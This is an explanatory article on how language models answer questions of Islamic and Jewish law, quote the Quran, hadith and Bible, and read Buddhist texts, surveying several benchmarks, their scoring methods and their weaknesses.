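# How language models perform on religious law and scripture

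## What religious-law and scripture questions demand of a language model

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment of text, using patterns from a vast amount of earlier writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them religious questions, such as which blessing goes with a bowl of granola, whether a contract is lawful, or how an estate divides among a widow and two sons. Some developers have built chatbots specifically for religion. A student in Kolkata launched QuranGPT in 2023, and hundreds of thousands of people have since used it, according to Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?*.

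Most research on how well models answer questions about religious law and scripture concerns fiqh and halakha. Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence, the rulings that jurists derive from the sources of Islamic law. Halakha is Jewish law, which developed through the Talmud, its commentaries, legal codes and responsa. A responsum is a rabbi's written answer to a legal question, which later authorities can cite. Both fiqh and halakha cover prayer, food, marriage, trade and property. Neither works like a statute book with one entry per question, so a model's test score means little unless the reader knows what the questions required.

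### How a jurist reaches a ruling in fiqh

A Muslim jurist starts from the Quran and from hadith, reports of what Muhammad said or did. Each hadith has a chain of transmitters (isnad) and a text (matn), and scholars judge its reliability largely by the chain. For the many cases these sources leave open, Sunni jurists turn to scholarly consensus and to qiyas, or legal analogy. In qiyas, the jurist takes a case with a known ruling, identifies its 'illa (the legal cause on which the ruling depends), and extends the ruling to a new case that shares it. Establishing the cause takes most of the effort. The textbook example is the prohibition of wine, which extends to intoxicating drinks the text never mentions if the cause is intoxication, but not if it is something peculiar to grapes.

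Jurists do this work inside schools, traditions of legal method and doctrine. The four large Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. They share the Quran and the hadith but differ over what else counts as a source of law. Maliki jurists give legal weight to the practice of the early community in Medina, while Shafi'i jurists reject local practice as a source. Most Twelver Shi'i jurists include the reports of their Imams among the hadith, and they list reason as a source where Sunni jurists list qiyas. Jurists also hold closely to the text in matters of worship and give more room to public welfare in commerce, as *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 38 legal works of seven schools, points out.

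Muslim scholars regard much of this variety as legitimate. The Amman Message, a declaration that began in Jordan in 2004, recognises eight schools, describes their disagreements as being over the branches of the law, not its fundamentals, and calls such disagreement a mercy. But it also forbids anyone to issue a fatwa (a scholar's answer to a question of Islamic law) without following the schools' methodology. An answer is therefore correct or incorrect within a method, and a respondent who picks the most convenient ruling from each school has not followed any of them.

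### How a rabbi reaches a ruling in halakha

The Torah, the five books of Moses, supplies the commandments. The Talmud records generations of argument about how to apply them, often giving both sides without a verdict. Medieval commentators, roughly from the eleventh century to the fifteenth, explained those arguments and took positions on them. Codifiers organized the results, as Maimonides did in the *Mishneh Torah* and Joseph Karo did in the *Shulchan Aruch* of 1563, which is still the code Jews consult most widely. The codes cover ordinary cases, and rabbis address many of the others in responsa, their written answers to questions.

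A rabbi needs conventions for deciding between so many opinions. Sephardi Jews generally follow Karo, and Ashkenazi Jews generally follow his contemporary Moses Isserles where the two differ. On a widely held Orthodox view, later authorities cannot overrule the medieval ones unless another early authority supports them. The decision also belongs to people, and an undated rabbinic answer about AI on Yeshiva.co cites the Talmudic teaching that the judgment of human scholars outweighs even a sign from heaven. Precedent does not settle every question, however. A Talmudic passage in Sefaria's *NLP And Psak*, a collection of sources for study, contains the principle that a judge has only what his own eyes see and must rule by his own understanding.

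### A question about rain

Muslims pray five times a day, each prayer within its own set period. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether worshippers may combine two prayers in heavy rain, so that they walk to the mosque once instead of twice. This everyday question has at least three right answers.

A careful respondent first asks about the relevant facts or states what it is assuming. These facts are whether the person means the noon and afternoon prayers or the sunset and night prayers, and whether the person is at home or on a journey, which most schools treat as a separate reason for combining prayers.

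The answer also depends on the questioner's school of law. Shafi'i jurists allow both pairs of prayers to be combined in rain, Maliki and Hanbali jurists allow only the sunset and night prayers to be combined, and Hanafi jurists ordinarily allow neither, according to an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo on how accurately chatbots answer such questions. A bare "yes" is therefore correct only for followers of some schools. If the person hasn't named a school, the model has to ask which one they follow or set out each school's position.

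The model must also find the text. The relevant hadith, in the collection *Sahih Muslim*, reports that Muhammad combined both pairs of prayers in Medina when there was neither danger nor rain. His companion Ibn Abbas explained that Muhammad wanted to spare his community hardship. Quoting the hadith settles very little about rain, because on its face it describes a dry day. A jurist could read the mention of rain as a sign that rain was already a familiar excuse, or could take hardship as the legal cause and ask whether rain is hardship enough. Neither reading explains why a school would allow combining the evening pair but not the daytime pair. To explain that, a jurist needs the school's own books.

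The rules are simple to apply here. A Hanafi at home should pray each prayer in its time, while a Shafi'i may combine them, subject to any conditions the school sets. The answer should mention that the schools disagree and should not sound more certain than the sources allow. For instance, the Hanafi rule covers ordinary circumstances, and an answer that omits this qualifier overstates the rule.

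A model should sometimes decline to give a ruling. If the questioner adds that walking in the wet aggravates an illness, the issue becomes this person's hardship rather than the rain, and a scholar who can ask further questions should judge it. Muslim tradition respects such restraint. A man once travelled six months to ask a question of Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, and Malik told him to go home and report that Malik did not know. Prothom Alo retells the story in a companion article on why Muslims should not accept rulings from AI, and contrasts Malik with chatbots that answer every question without hesitation.

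Omar Amer, a master's student at a university in Mali, put thirty questions to models such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which was renamed Gemini in early 2024. The reply that led the newspaper to the rain question went wrong at a much earlier step. It restricted combining prayers to travel and to *hadana*, a family-law term for the care of children that has nothing to do with prayer. The test predates Bard's renaming, so it illustrates a kind of error but doesn't show how often current models make it.

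Disagreement also showed up in a very small trial on Jewish law. The rabbi who wrote the Yeshiva.co answer asked three models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were accurate on the foods with one correct answer. On foods that authorities disagree about, the models gave different answers and varied in accuracy. A trial of seven foods and three unnamed models is only anecdotal, but it suggests that a high score on settled questions is weak evidence of how a model will do on disputed ones.

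Test designers usually handle disagreement by writing questions that exclude it. Elmahjub and colleagues supply the book, its author and its school with the query wherever a task needs them, so that only one answer is correct. This makes grading possible, but it also means the model doesn't have to choose a school, which an ordinary questioner may well not specify.

### Why an invented source spoils a correct answer

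Suppose the model gives a Shafi'i the correct permission but supports it with a hadith that does not exist. The advice does no harm this time, but the answer still fails because a ruling in either tradition draws its authority from its source. About Islam's *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (2025) treats the chain of transmission as the basis of authentic Islamic knowledge, and an invented hadith has no chain. Likewise, a responsum carries weight with a later rabbi who can look it up and examine its argument. Without a real source, the reader cannot tell a sound ruling from a fluent guess, and anyone who repeats the invented source passes on a false text.

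In *When Rabbis Meet AI* (Jewish Action, Spring 2026), Rabbi Yitzi Genack of Pittsburgh recalls asking a chatbot for a sheet of sources for a class. It produced a paragraph attributed, with an exact reference, to *Iggerot Moshe*, the responsa of the twentieth-century authority Moshe Feinstein. When he checked the book, the passage was not there.

Invention is only one way for a citation to go wrong:

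- A **fabricated citation** is a verse, report, book passage or ruling that does not exist.
- A **misquotation** is a real passage with wrong words, such as the Medina hadith with "rain" changed to "travel".
- A **misattribution** credits a real passage or opinion to the wrong source, person or school. A reply that presents the Shafi'i permission as Hanafi doctrine commits this error.

Each error calls for a different check. A reader can catch a fabrication by searching the cited book, and a misquotation by comparing the wording with the original. A misattributed opinion may come without a citation to check, and because some jurist did hold the view, the reader has to know the schools to notice the error.

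Researchers often call all of these "hallucination", and the word can cover still more. Elmahjub and colleagues automatically count every answer marked "incorrect" as a hallucination, whether or not it contains an invented source, so their hallucination rates are not rates of false citation.

### Information about the law and a ruling for a person

Someone who asks "What do Hanafi jurists hold about combining prayers in rain?" wants information, which any well-informed person may give, but someone who asks "May I combine them tonight, given my illness?" wants a ruling. In Islam, a scholar called a mufti answers the second kind of question with a fatwa, which Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, defines as a clarification of the law in response to a petitioner's question. A fatwa guides the person who asked and, as Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings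 on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* notes, is not binding like a court order. In Judaism, a ruling is called *psak*. A legal text in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate* similarly treats deciding an actual incident as ruling, but allows a student to give an opinion on the abstract question of which authority to follow.

The questioner's circumstances can reverse the answer. In a report from the hadith collection *Sunan Abi Dawud*, an old man asked Muhammad whether he might kiss his wife while fasting, and Muhammad allowed it, but he refused a young man who asked the same thing. A model that receives only the wording of the question has no way to produce that pair of answers, however many law books its training data contained. Raskin's *AI Paskening Halacha* likewise argues that a rabbi applying Jewish law must know the sources, the details of the case and how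 the law applies to the questioner's situation, and that AI can help far more with collecting information than with assessing the person.

Religious authorities mostly accept AI as a research aid and reject it as a source of rulings. Egypt's Grand Mufti ruled on 22 September 2025 that Muslims may not rely on AI applications for a fatwa (Dar Al-Ifta, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*). In *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, an article on the website of Jordan's fatwa department, al-Sharif (2026) would let a mufti use AI to gather opinions and evidence under his supervision. The Yeshiva.co answer similarly reserves AI for scholars who check everything before believing it.

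These positions include two different objections. The first is that the answers are unreliable, which better models could in principle fix. The second is that a model lacks the standing to issue rulings, and higher test scores would not change that. Dar Al-Ifta requires a mufti to be a legally accountable Muslim, and Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* contains the argument that only someone bound by the commandments can create a halakhic ruling.

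### How researchers turn answers into scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a method of grading. In the simplest kind, multiple choice, the model picks an answer from a list and a program checks the letter. Grading is easy and exact, but with four options random guessing scores 25% on average, and a model may pick the correct ruling from the list when it could not have stated it unprompted.

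A free-text answer is closer to what a real questioner receives, but it is much harder to mark. The grader compares it with a reference answer, usually one an expert wrote or took from an authoritative book. Since experts are slow and expensive, researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that grades the first. Elmahjub and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, which gave 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partly correct one, 0 for an incorrect one and −1 for a refusal.

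One of their items concerns *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods that arrive later. The question's premise was that Abu Hanifa, for whom the Hanafi school is named, required the contract to mention eight conditions, but the reference answer lists six. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick supplied eight, and the judge gave it a score of 0. Researchers call this a false-premise question because it includes an untrue assumption to test whether the model corrects it.

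To test the judge, two specialists in Islamic law graded 140 of the answers without seeing each other's marks or the judge's. The specialists' agreement on the scores was 0.73 by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck and is 1 when agreement is perfect. The figure for the specialists and the judge together was 0.816. This is respectable agreement, but it does not protect against a faulty reference answer. If the reference leaves out a legitimate opinion, a model that gives that opinion loses marks, and a specialist working from the same reference may well deduct them too.

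Scores also depend on what the model receives before it answers. In few-shot prompting, the researcher puts a few worked examples before the question; zero-shot prompting includes none. Examples show the expected form of an answer, but they cannot supply the contents of a book the model has not learned. Retrieval can supply them by searching a collection of texts and giving the model the passages it finds. The score then depends on both the search and the model. Elmahjub and colleagues tested their models without retrieval.

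A model abstains when it declines to answer, whether or not it could have answered correctly. A benchmark that counts abstentions as errors rewards guessing, which is the opposite of Malik's example. One that counts only wrong answers would give a perfect score to a model that never answers, so readers need both the abstention rate and the error rate.

Contamination means that the test material was already in the model's training data, so a good score may reflect memorisation of the test. In this field, the training data should include the Quran and the Talmud. The problem arises when it also includes the questions with their answers, or the page from which the examiner took them. Elmahjub and colleagues favoured works that get little discussion online, and they withheld 80% of their items from publication. One drawback is that a test of less familiar books is probably harder than the questions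 most people ask a chatbot.

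## Tests of recall and reading

Recall is the easiest of these demands to test on its own. An examiner withholds a detail about a text with settled wording, such as the Quran, and checks whether the model can supply it. In a reading test, the examiner provides the passage, so the model has to understand it but not remember it. Other tests measure religious bias. Researchers use the AllFaith Benchmark, for example, to check whether models leave religion out of ethical advice and whether they nudge people toward some faiths and away from others, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026).

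### Making questions out of scripture

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic: 2,013 on the Quran, 4,000 on hadith and 4,000 on fiqh. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the team gave the questions to 26 models, with no worked examples and an instruction to reply with a single letter. The overall score, a plain average of the three subjects, ranged from 39.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to 93.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Models differed most on the Quran, where the same two scored 32.4% and 99.3%. Anyone can submit a newer model to the team's public leaderboard.

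A program generated the Quran questions from the text, and much of their difficulty comes from the wrong options. For example, one question is which verse comes fifth in the sura (chapter) al-Tariq. The right answer is "So let man consider from what he was created." The wrong options are a verse from two places away in the same sura, the most similarly worded verse the program can find anywhere in the Quran, and "no verse." Sometimes "no verse" is correct because the position is past the end of the sura. A model that has only loosely memorized the passage will recognize at least two of these options.

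For the hadith questions, Abdelaal and colleagues removed the isnad because the transmitters' names could reveal which collection a report comes from. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three models answered correctly, for each of the seven question types on the Quran and hadith.

| Question type | Example | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek v3.2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
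| Verse at a given position | Which is verse 5 of al-Tariq? | 99.1 | 41.5 | 26.6 |
| Sura of a given verse | Which sura has "The people of Lot denied the messengers"? | 99.4 | 78.5 | 40.3 |
| Number of verses | How many verses does al-Kahf have? | 100 | 99.1 | 29.8 |
| Source of a hadith | Which collection has the report about reciting the last two verses of al-Baqara at night? | 96.4 | 72.0 | 37.9 |
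| Missing word | Which verb completes a hadith about old age and greed? | 95.8 | 83.3 | 49.8 |
| Chapter of a hadith | Where does *Sunan Abi Dawud* place a report on raising the hands to begin prayer? | 96.9 | 88.3 | 63.3 |
| Authenticity of a hadith | How reliable is "Associate with the boor, and he will treat you roughly"? | 82.9 | 40.9 | 15.5 |

DeepSeek v3.2 could give the length of nearly every sura and could usually place a verse in the right one, but it identified the verse at a given position less than half the time. A model can evidently learn much of the Quran's text without learning the verse numbers. Someone who asks such a model for a reference may well get the right sura with the wrong verse number.

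Judging authenticity was the lowest-scoring hadith task for 25 of the 26 models. Abdelaal and colleagues call chapter classification the hardest, but it was among the easiest by their own scores. Authenticity also matters most for the law, because a jurist needs to know whether a report is reliable before basing a ruling on it. The authenticity scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the team used lines of Arabic poetry as "fabricated" examples instead of false reports that circulate as hadith. Recognizing that a line of poetry isn't a hadith is much easier than detecting a forgery that imitates the style of a real one.

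The fiqh questions took more preparation, because rulings don't come numbered like verses. OpenAI models extracted 2,163 of them from one book, Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, and GPT-5.1 turned them into questions of five types:

- **One school's ruling.** What is the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation? It is a communal obligation, which the community meets if enough of its members do it.
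- **Several facts combined.** Shafi'i jurists dislike writing on graves; what exception do they make? They make one for a scholar's grave.
- **Parts of an act.** What follows if a Maliki leaves out the intention in ritual bathing? The bath is invalid.
- **Comparison.** What do the schools disagree about when a traveller shortens the prayer? They disagree over whether shortening is obligatory, strongly recommended or merely permitted.
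- **School preference.** May a previously married woman marry without a guardian? Each option is the correct ruling of one school, so the 800 questions of this type show which school a model leans toward and don't count in the score.

Gemini 3 Flash led here too, with 89.1%. OpenAI's models gained no visible advantage from having helped to write the test: GPT-5.1 scored 81.5%.

A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University checked 213 of the fiqh questions. He approved 207, wanted small changes to three and rejected three for factual errors. If that rate holds for the rest, one or two questions in every hundred have a faulty answer key. Abdelaal and colleagues show that Gemini 3 Flash's 1.5-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions, but their statistical test can't detect errors in the answer key.

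### What is left after guessing

Suppose that a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Its expected score *s* is then

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

On this assumption, the correction lowers Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 93.8% to 92%, but it lowers GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 39.8% to 20%, and its score on the Quran from 32.4% to about 10%.

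But few models guess blindly. A model that knows none of the answers but can always rule out two of the four options will score about 50%, which the formula corrects to about 33%. The corrected score is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on what a model securely knows than as a measurement of it.

Small differences from 25% can also be due to chance. On the 1,066 questions about verse positions, random guessing would score between roughly 22% and 28% in 95% of attempts, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 26.6% is no evidence that it did better than guessing. Guessing would almost never produce a score as low as the model's 15.5% on the authenticity test, which had about 1,000 questions. Either the model systematically chose wrong grades or it often failed to reply with a letter. Abdelaal and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens (word fragments) and marked invalid replies as errors.

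Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 beat the smaller Sonnet 4.5 on the Quran and on hadith, but scored 72.7% on fiqh against Sonnet's 84.9%. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that Opus has difficulty comparing schools of Islamic law. The same marking rule may also have lowered its score, if Opus gave explanations where only a letter counted. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

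### Clues in the options and answers seen before

Cueing happens when the answer options help give away the answer. The hadith about raising the hands mentions the start of prayer, and the chapter options include Prayer, Food and Knowledge. A reader who had never opened *Sunan Abi Dawud* would pick the right chapter, which may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo did better at identifying chapters than at any other hadith task.

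Some of the sample fiqh questions have subtler clues. In English translation, three of the four options on the traveller's prayer contain the word "only", while the correct one lists three technical classifications. In the question on ritual bathing, "valid with sin" and "valid with sin only" are too similar for either to be the single right answer. The correct option is also the longest in the samples on graves, bathing and travel. Three samples are too few to show how common this is in the whole test, and clues didn't make the comparison questions easy, since Abdelaal and colleagues report that the best model answered 76.7% of them correctly. Examiners can check for such clues by giving a model the options without the question. A score well above 25%, the rate expected from guessing, would mean that the options give away some of the answers.

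Models are less likely to have trained on the test questions themselves. A program generated the Quran and hadith questions, so they are unlikely to have been online beforehand, and Abdelaal and colleagues offer the set only through their leaderboard.

They also argue that their Quran questions test understanding rather than memorisation, partly because memorisation would have given every model a high score. This doesn't follow, because models differ in size and training and so memorise to different degrees. A human reciter would also rely on memory to know which verse comes fifth in al-Tariq.

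### The same models in three formats

IslamicMMLU has only multiple-choice questions. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) presents IslamicTurathBench, a test with three question formats. Its 3,465 questions come from 35 works written over more than twelve centuries, in seven fields: Quranic studies, hadith studies, theology, law, legal theory, Sufism and the life of Muhammad. Of these questions, 2,276 are multiple-choice, 417 are about a passage that the model receives, and 772 require the model to answer from memory in its own words.

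The questions also have three levels of difficulty. In law, a beginner's question is when someone who is fasting must break the fast. An intermediate one is whether, on the stronger Shafi'i view, a husband may appoint one wife as his agent to divorce another. An advanced one requires the model to give the 'illa, or legal cause, for counting certain conjoined twins as two heirs rather than one.

Gaben and colleagues tested ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026. The scores below are out of 100, and each field and level counts equally.

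| System | Multiple choice | Reading a passage | Free text from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.2 | 94.2 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.0 | 92.6 | 59.3 |
| ALLaM-2-34B | 78.3 | 87.1 | 62.1 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 71.7 | 81.1 | 37.3 |
| ALLaM-2-7B | 70.9 | 58.2 | 33.8 |
| Average of all ten | 80.8 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

The bottom two rows show the risk of relying on one format most clearly. The two Arabic-specialised models there differ by less than a point on multiple choice, but Fanar-C-2-27B scores 23 points higher on reading a passage. Rankings can also reverse, as with DeepSeek-R1, which scores higher than ALLaM-2-34B on multiple choice but lower when the models have to produce the answer.

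The loss of lucky guesses explains only part of the drop from multiple choice to free text. Correcting the multiple-choice average of 80.8 for blind guessing lowers it to 74.3, which is still 17 points above the free-text average. Part of the remaining gap is probably due to models recognising answers they couldn't have produced. But Gaben and colleagues didn't put the same questions in all three formats, so some of the gap may come from harder questions or stricter marking. For example, a free-text answer loses marks if it lists only four of five required items, and no multiple-choice question is marked that way.

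Reading scores are high partly because some questions can be answered almost by copying from the passage. In one sample, the passage numbers five kinds of implied meaning and the task is to list them. The ten systems' average reading score fell from 93.2 on beginners' questions to 73.4 on advanced ones, where a model may have to weigh conflicting views. Their multiple-choice average fell only from 84.7 to 77.2. Because the reading questions supply the text, much of their difficulty at the advanced level evidently came from something other than remembering it.

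Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions without consulting any books. They scored 88.4 on multiple choice, 63.2 on reading and 74.8 on free text. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100, 92.8 and 77.1. Its lead in free text is about two points on 42 questions, which is too small to show that it is better than the professors, and GPT-5.1 scored below them there with 66.7. The professors' reading score probably understates how well they understood the passages, since they scored higher from memory than with the text in front of them. They may have lost marks for brief answers, because the judge models were instructed to deduct marks for anything incomplete.

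Those judges were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third model settled large disagreements. The two agreed closely (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but there is little evidence that they mark as a scholar would, since an Islamic-studies reviewer compared five candidate judges on only 20 questions. Both judges also come from the companies whose models finished first and second.

The way the questions were corrected also tilts the results slightly in the same direction. After a trial run, experts rechecked 462 suspect questions and corrected 112 of them, including 12 answer keys. A question could be suspect because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had both done badly on it. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it is likely to miss a wrong key that both models happened to match. The effect is probably small compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 11-point lead over GPT-5.1 in free text.

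Gaben and colleagues also had the systems state their confidence with every written answer, and on average it was higher than the quality of the answers. GPT-5.1's stated confidence was better than the other systems' at separating good free-text answers from bad ones, but it still exceeded the average quality of its free-text answers by about 25 points. Gaben and colleagues have published all the questions with their answers, so new models may train on them, and later results on this test will need further caution.

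### When the examiner hands out the books

*QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with one part on inheritance and another on general Islamic knowledge. For the general part, experts drew four-option questions from 25 classical books. One beginner question asks how long a resident may keep wiping over leather socks instead of washing the feet before prayer (a day and a night). An intermediate question asks for a condition that the base case must meet in qiyas, or reasoning by analogy, and the answer is that it must not itself derive from another base case. A model that knows this condition may still be unable to draw a sound analogy.

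Nine teams scored between 78.7% and 93.7%. These figures are similar to the better IslamicMMLU scores, but they measure something different, because the organisers gave the teams the books from which the answers came. Most teams built systems that searched these books. Tokenizers United's accuracy on the practice questions ranged from 44.3% to 84.3% depending on how the team configured its system. The competition results therefore measure whole systems, and the 93.7% score does not show how much a language model remembers of the classical tradition.

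### Buddhist history and Buddhist languages

In Buddhist studies, too, the best models are nearing the maximum score on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. One growing test of Buddhist history had 250 four-option questions by August 2026, and the best open-weight models, whose files anyone may download, answered 92% to 95% correctly. The best model small enough to run on a researcher's own computer scored 84%. Near the maximum, a difference of a point or two between models means little.

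That test also gives a good reason to distrust a single low score. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got 77 of 210 questions right in April and 199 of 250 in August. The forty added questions could have raised its total to at most 117. The model itself had not changed, so most of the jump must come from how the test was run.

*DharmaBench* (Golan Hashiloni, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can read Buddhist texts in their original languages, which takes much more than knowing about Buddhism. It has 13 tasks, six in Sanskrit and seven in Classical Tibetan. In the detection tasks, a model marks the exact words that form a simile, a metaphor or a quotation from another work, or finds where a commentary on a given verse begins and ends. In the classification tasks, it labels whole passages as verse or prose, scripture or treatise, or native Tibetan work or translation. It also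 decides whether a commentary belongs to a given root text, which is slow work for the scholars who do it by hand.

The 25% baseline doesn't apply to these tasks. Blind guessing gets half of the verse-or-prose questions right, a tenth of those on Sanskrit metre, which has ten possible labels, and about 8% of those on the theme of a Tibetan canonical text, which has thirteen. Finding the boundaries of a quotation has no simple guessing rate. Surface clues matter here too, since lines of Tibetan verse end in a double stroke and a model can recognise verse without understanding it. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues tested models of early 2025 such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5, and concluded that these languages still posed serious difficulties for them. None of the 13 tasks requires a model to explain a doctrine or apply a monastic rule.

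*PaliBench* (2026) tested translation, which demands more of the reader. Ten models translated passages of the Buddhist canon from Pali, and a program compared the meaning of their translations with that of several human versions. For the best models, over 93% of passages differed from the human versions no more than those versions normally differ from one another. Every model also produced some translations well outside that range, from 3% to 40% of passages depending on the model. Most models' translations were close to the average of the human versions, so they may lose the differences of interpretation that lead scholars to translate the same passage again.

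## Quoting the Quran, hadith and Bible accurately

Choosing the right verse from four options is easier than writing it out, because any word in a quotation can be wrong. A reader who trusts the quotation marks probably won't check the wording.

### How a model writes a verse that does not exist

A language model writes by giving every possible next fragment of text a probability and choosing one of the likely ones, without consulting the Quran. Training rewards plausible continuations and by default includes no check against a source, a point El Ganadi makes about Islamic texts in *The Illusion of Knowledge*. The fluency of a quotation therefore does not indicate whether it is accurate.

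Famous passages appear so often in the training data that a model gives nearly all the probability to the correct next word. It gives the correct word less probability in a rarer verse, and the small chances of error accumulate with each word. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, it would write a 20-word verse correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Real errors aren't independent, because a model that has written one wrong word continues from that word. The Quran also repeats many phrases with slight changes, so a model can begin one verse, reach a phrase it shares with another, and continue with the other verse.

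*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on answers in which models cite scripture. In one example, a model was asked for evidence that prophets do not know the unseen. Its answer included an invented verse to the effect that Solomon had no expenditure, that he does not know the unseen of the heavens and the earth, and that God knows what you do. This resembles a real verse, Quran 49:18, in which God knows the unseen of the heavens and the earth and sees what you do. Because the invented verse uses real vocabulary and ends with a formula in the Quran's style, a reader who knows the style but not the text could easily accept it.

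### What a checker can compare a quotation with

Quotations from the Quran are relatively easy to check. It has 6,236 verses by the usual count, in settled wording, and a program can store them all and search for a match. However, printed Qurans use an older spelling than modern Arabic, writers often leave out the vowel marks, and Muslims recognise several readings that differ in some vowels and words. A checker therefore has to pick an edition and standardise the spelling before it compares anything.

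Hadith quotations are much harder to check than Quran quotations. The collections are far larger, and one event may appear in several of them, in different words and through different transmitters, and each version is a genuine text. Abdelaal and colleagues had to filter near-identical reports out of their IslamicMMLU questions because a report found in two collections has no single correct source. A close but inexact match doesn't by itself show whether the model altered one version or quoted another. A report missing from the six canonical Sunni collections may still be in another book.

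Hadith scholars also grade reports as authentic, good, weak or fabricated, so "Is this hadith real?" can mean either whether the words appear in a collection or whether Muhammad said them. A model can quote a fabricated report word for word, because the text exists and is often very old, but the quotation is worthless as evidence for a ruling. A hadith that the model made up, by contrast, does not appear in any collection.

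The Bible poses a different problem because most people quote it in translation. Psalm 23 opens "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not want" in the King James Version, while the New International Version has "I lack nothing" in place of "I shall not want". A checker that held only one of these versions would mark the other as a misquotation. The World English Bible has "I shall lack nothing", which looks like a garbled mixture of the two. The reference can also vary, since Bibles that follow the Greek numbering number this psalm 22.

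A fair test of Bible quotation would have to name the translation in the question, compare the answer with that edition, and score the chapter and verse separately from the wording. It would probably find large differences between translations, because the King James Version is out of copyright in most countries and widely copied online, while publishers restrict the copying of most modern versions. The scores in the rest of this section come from Arabic quotations of the Quran and hadith, so they don't show how accurately models quote the Bible.

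### How often the models misquoted

Mubarak and colleagues asked six models 251 questions on subjects such as Islamic law and Quranic interpretation, told them to cite evidence from the Quran and hadith, and gathered about 1,500 answers. Experts in Islamic studies then highlighted every passage that a model presented as a verse or a hadith and compared it with the Quran or the six collections.

One wrong word or vowel mark made the whole quotation incorrect, but missing vowel marks did not. An incomplete verse or hadith also counted as an error. The table gives the results for each model.

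| Model | Quran quotations | Wrong | Hadith quotations | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 16% | 654 | 41% |
| Gemma-2-9B, adapted, with retrieval | 1,634 | 18% | 467 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B, adapted | 548 | 35% | 372 | 62% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 58% | 83 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 93% | 55 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 95% | 564 | 99% |

Across the six models, 40% of the Quran quotations and 61% of the hadith quotations were wrong. These averages depend heavily on which models are included. Only three of Llama's 564 hadith quotations were correct, for example. Llama and Qwen are general multilingual models, while ALLaM and Jais focus on Arabic, and developers in Qatar had adapted Gemma for their Arabic system Fanar. All six are small models from 2025 or earlier, so the table is poor evidence about the large commercial models that most people now use.

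The rule on incomplete quotations inflates the error rates too. Preachers and jurists often quote only the clause they need, but under this rule an exact clause from a longer verse counts as wrong, just like the verse about Solomon. The instruction to cite evidence may also have led weaker models to write quotations they would otherwise have left out. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) reports less serious errors in AI-generated answers. The usual fault was a hadith with no book, chapter or number, which is less serious than an invented reference but no easier for readers to look up. References that looked authentic but were impossible to trace were rare.

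### Finding, judging and correcting a quotation

The competition tested whether programs could catch these errors, using three subtasks. The answer about the unseen illustrates all three. Besides the verse about Solomon, it contained a correctly quoted verse and a hadith: "The keys of the unseen are five; none knows them but God." The model wrote *ya'lamuhunna* for "knows them", but the canonical text has *ya'lamuha*. The two forms differ only in the pronoun at the end and have the same English translation.

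In the first subtask, a system has to find where each quotation starts and stops. It labels every character of the answer as Quran, hadith or neither. For each label, precision *P* is the share of the characters given that label that deserved it, and recall *R* is the share of the characters deserving it that got it. The two combine into

*F1* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

If a verse has 40 characters and a system marks all of them plus the next ten, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89. The official score averages F1 over the three labels with equal weight. Accuracy would be misleading because most characters are outside quotations, so a system could score well by marking nothing.

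The best team, Burhan AI, scored 90.06% with an OpenAI model that could write and run code. Isnad AI, which built its training examples from stock phrases such as "God Almighty said" and "Narrated by al-Bukhari", scored 66.97%. Models evidently introduce quotations in more ways than a list of phrases can cover.

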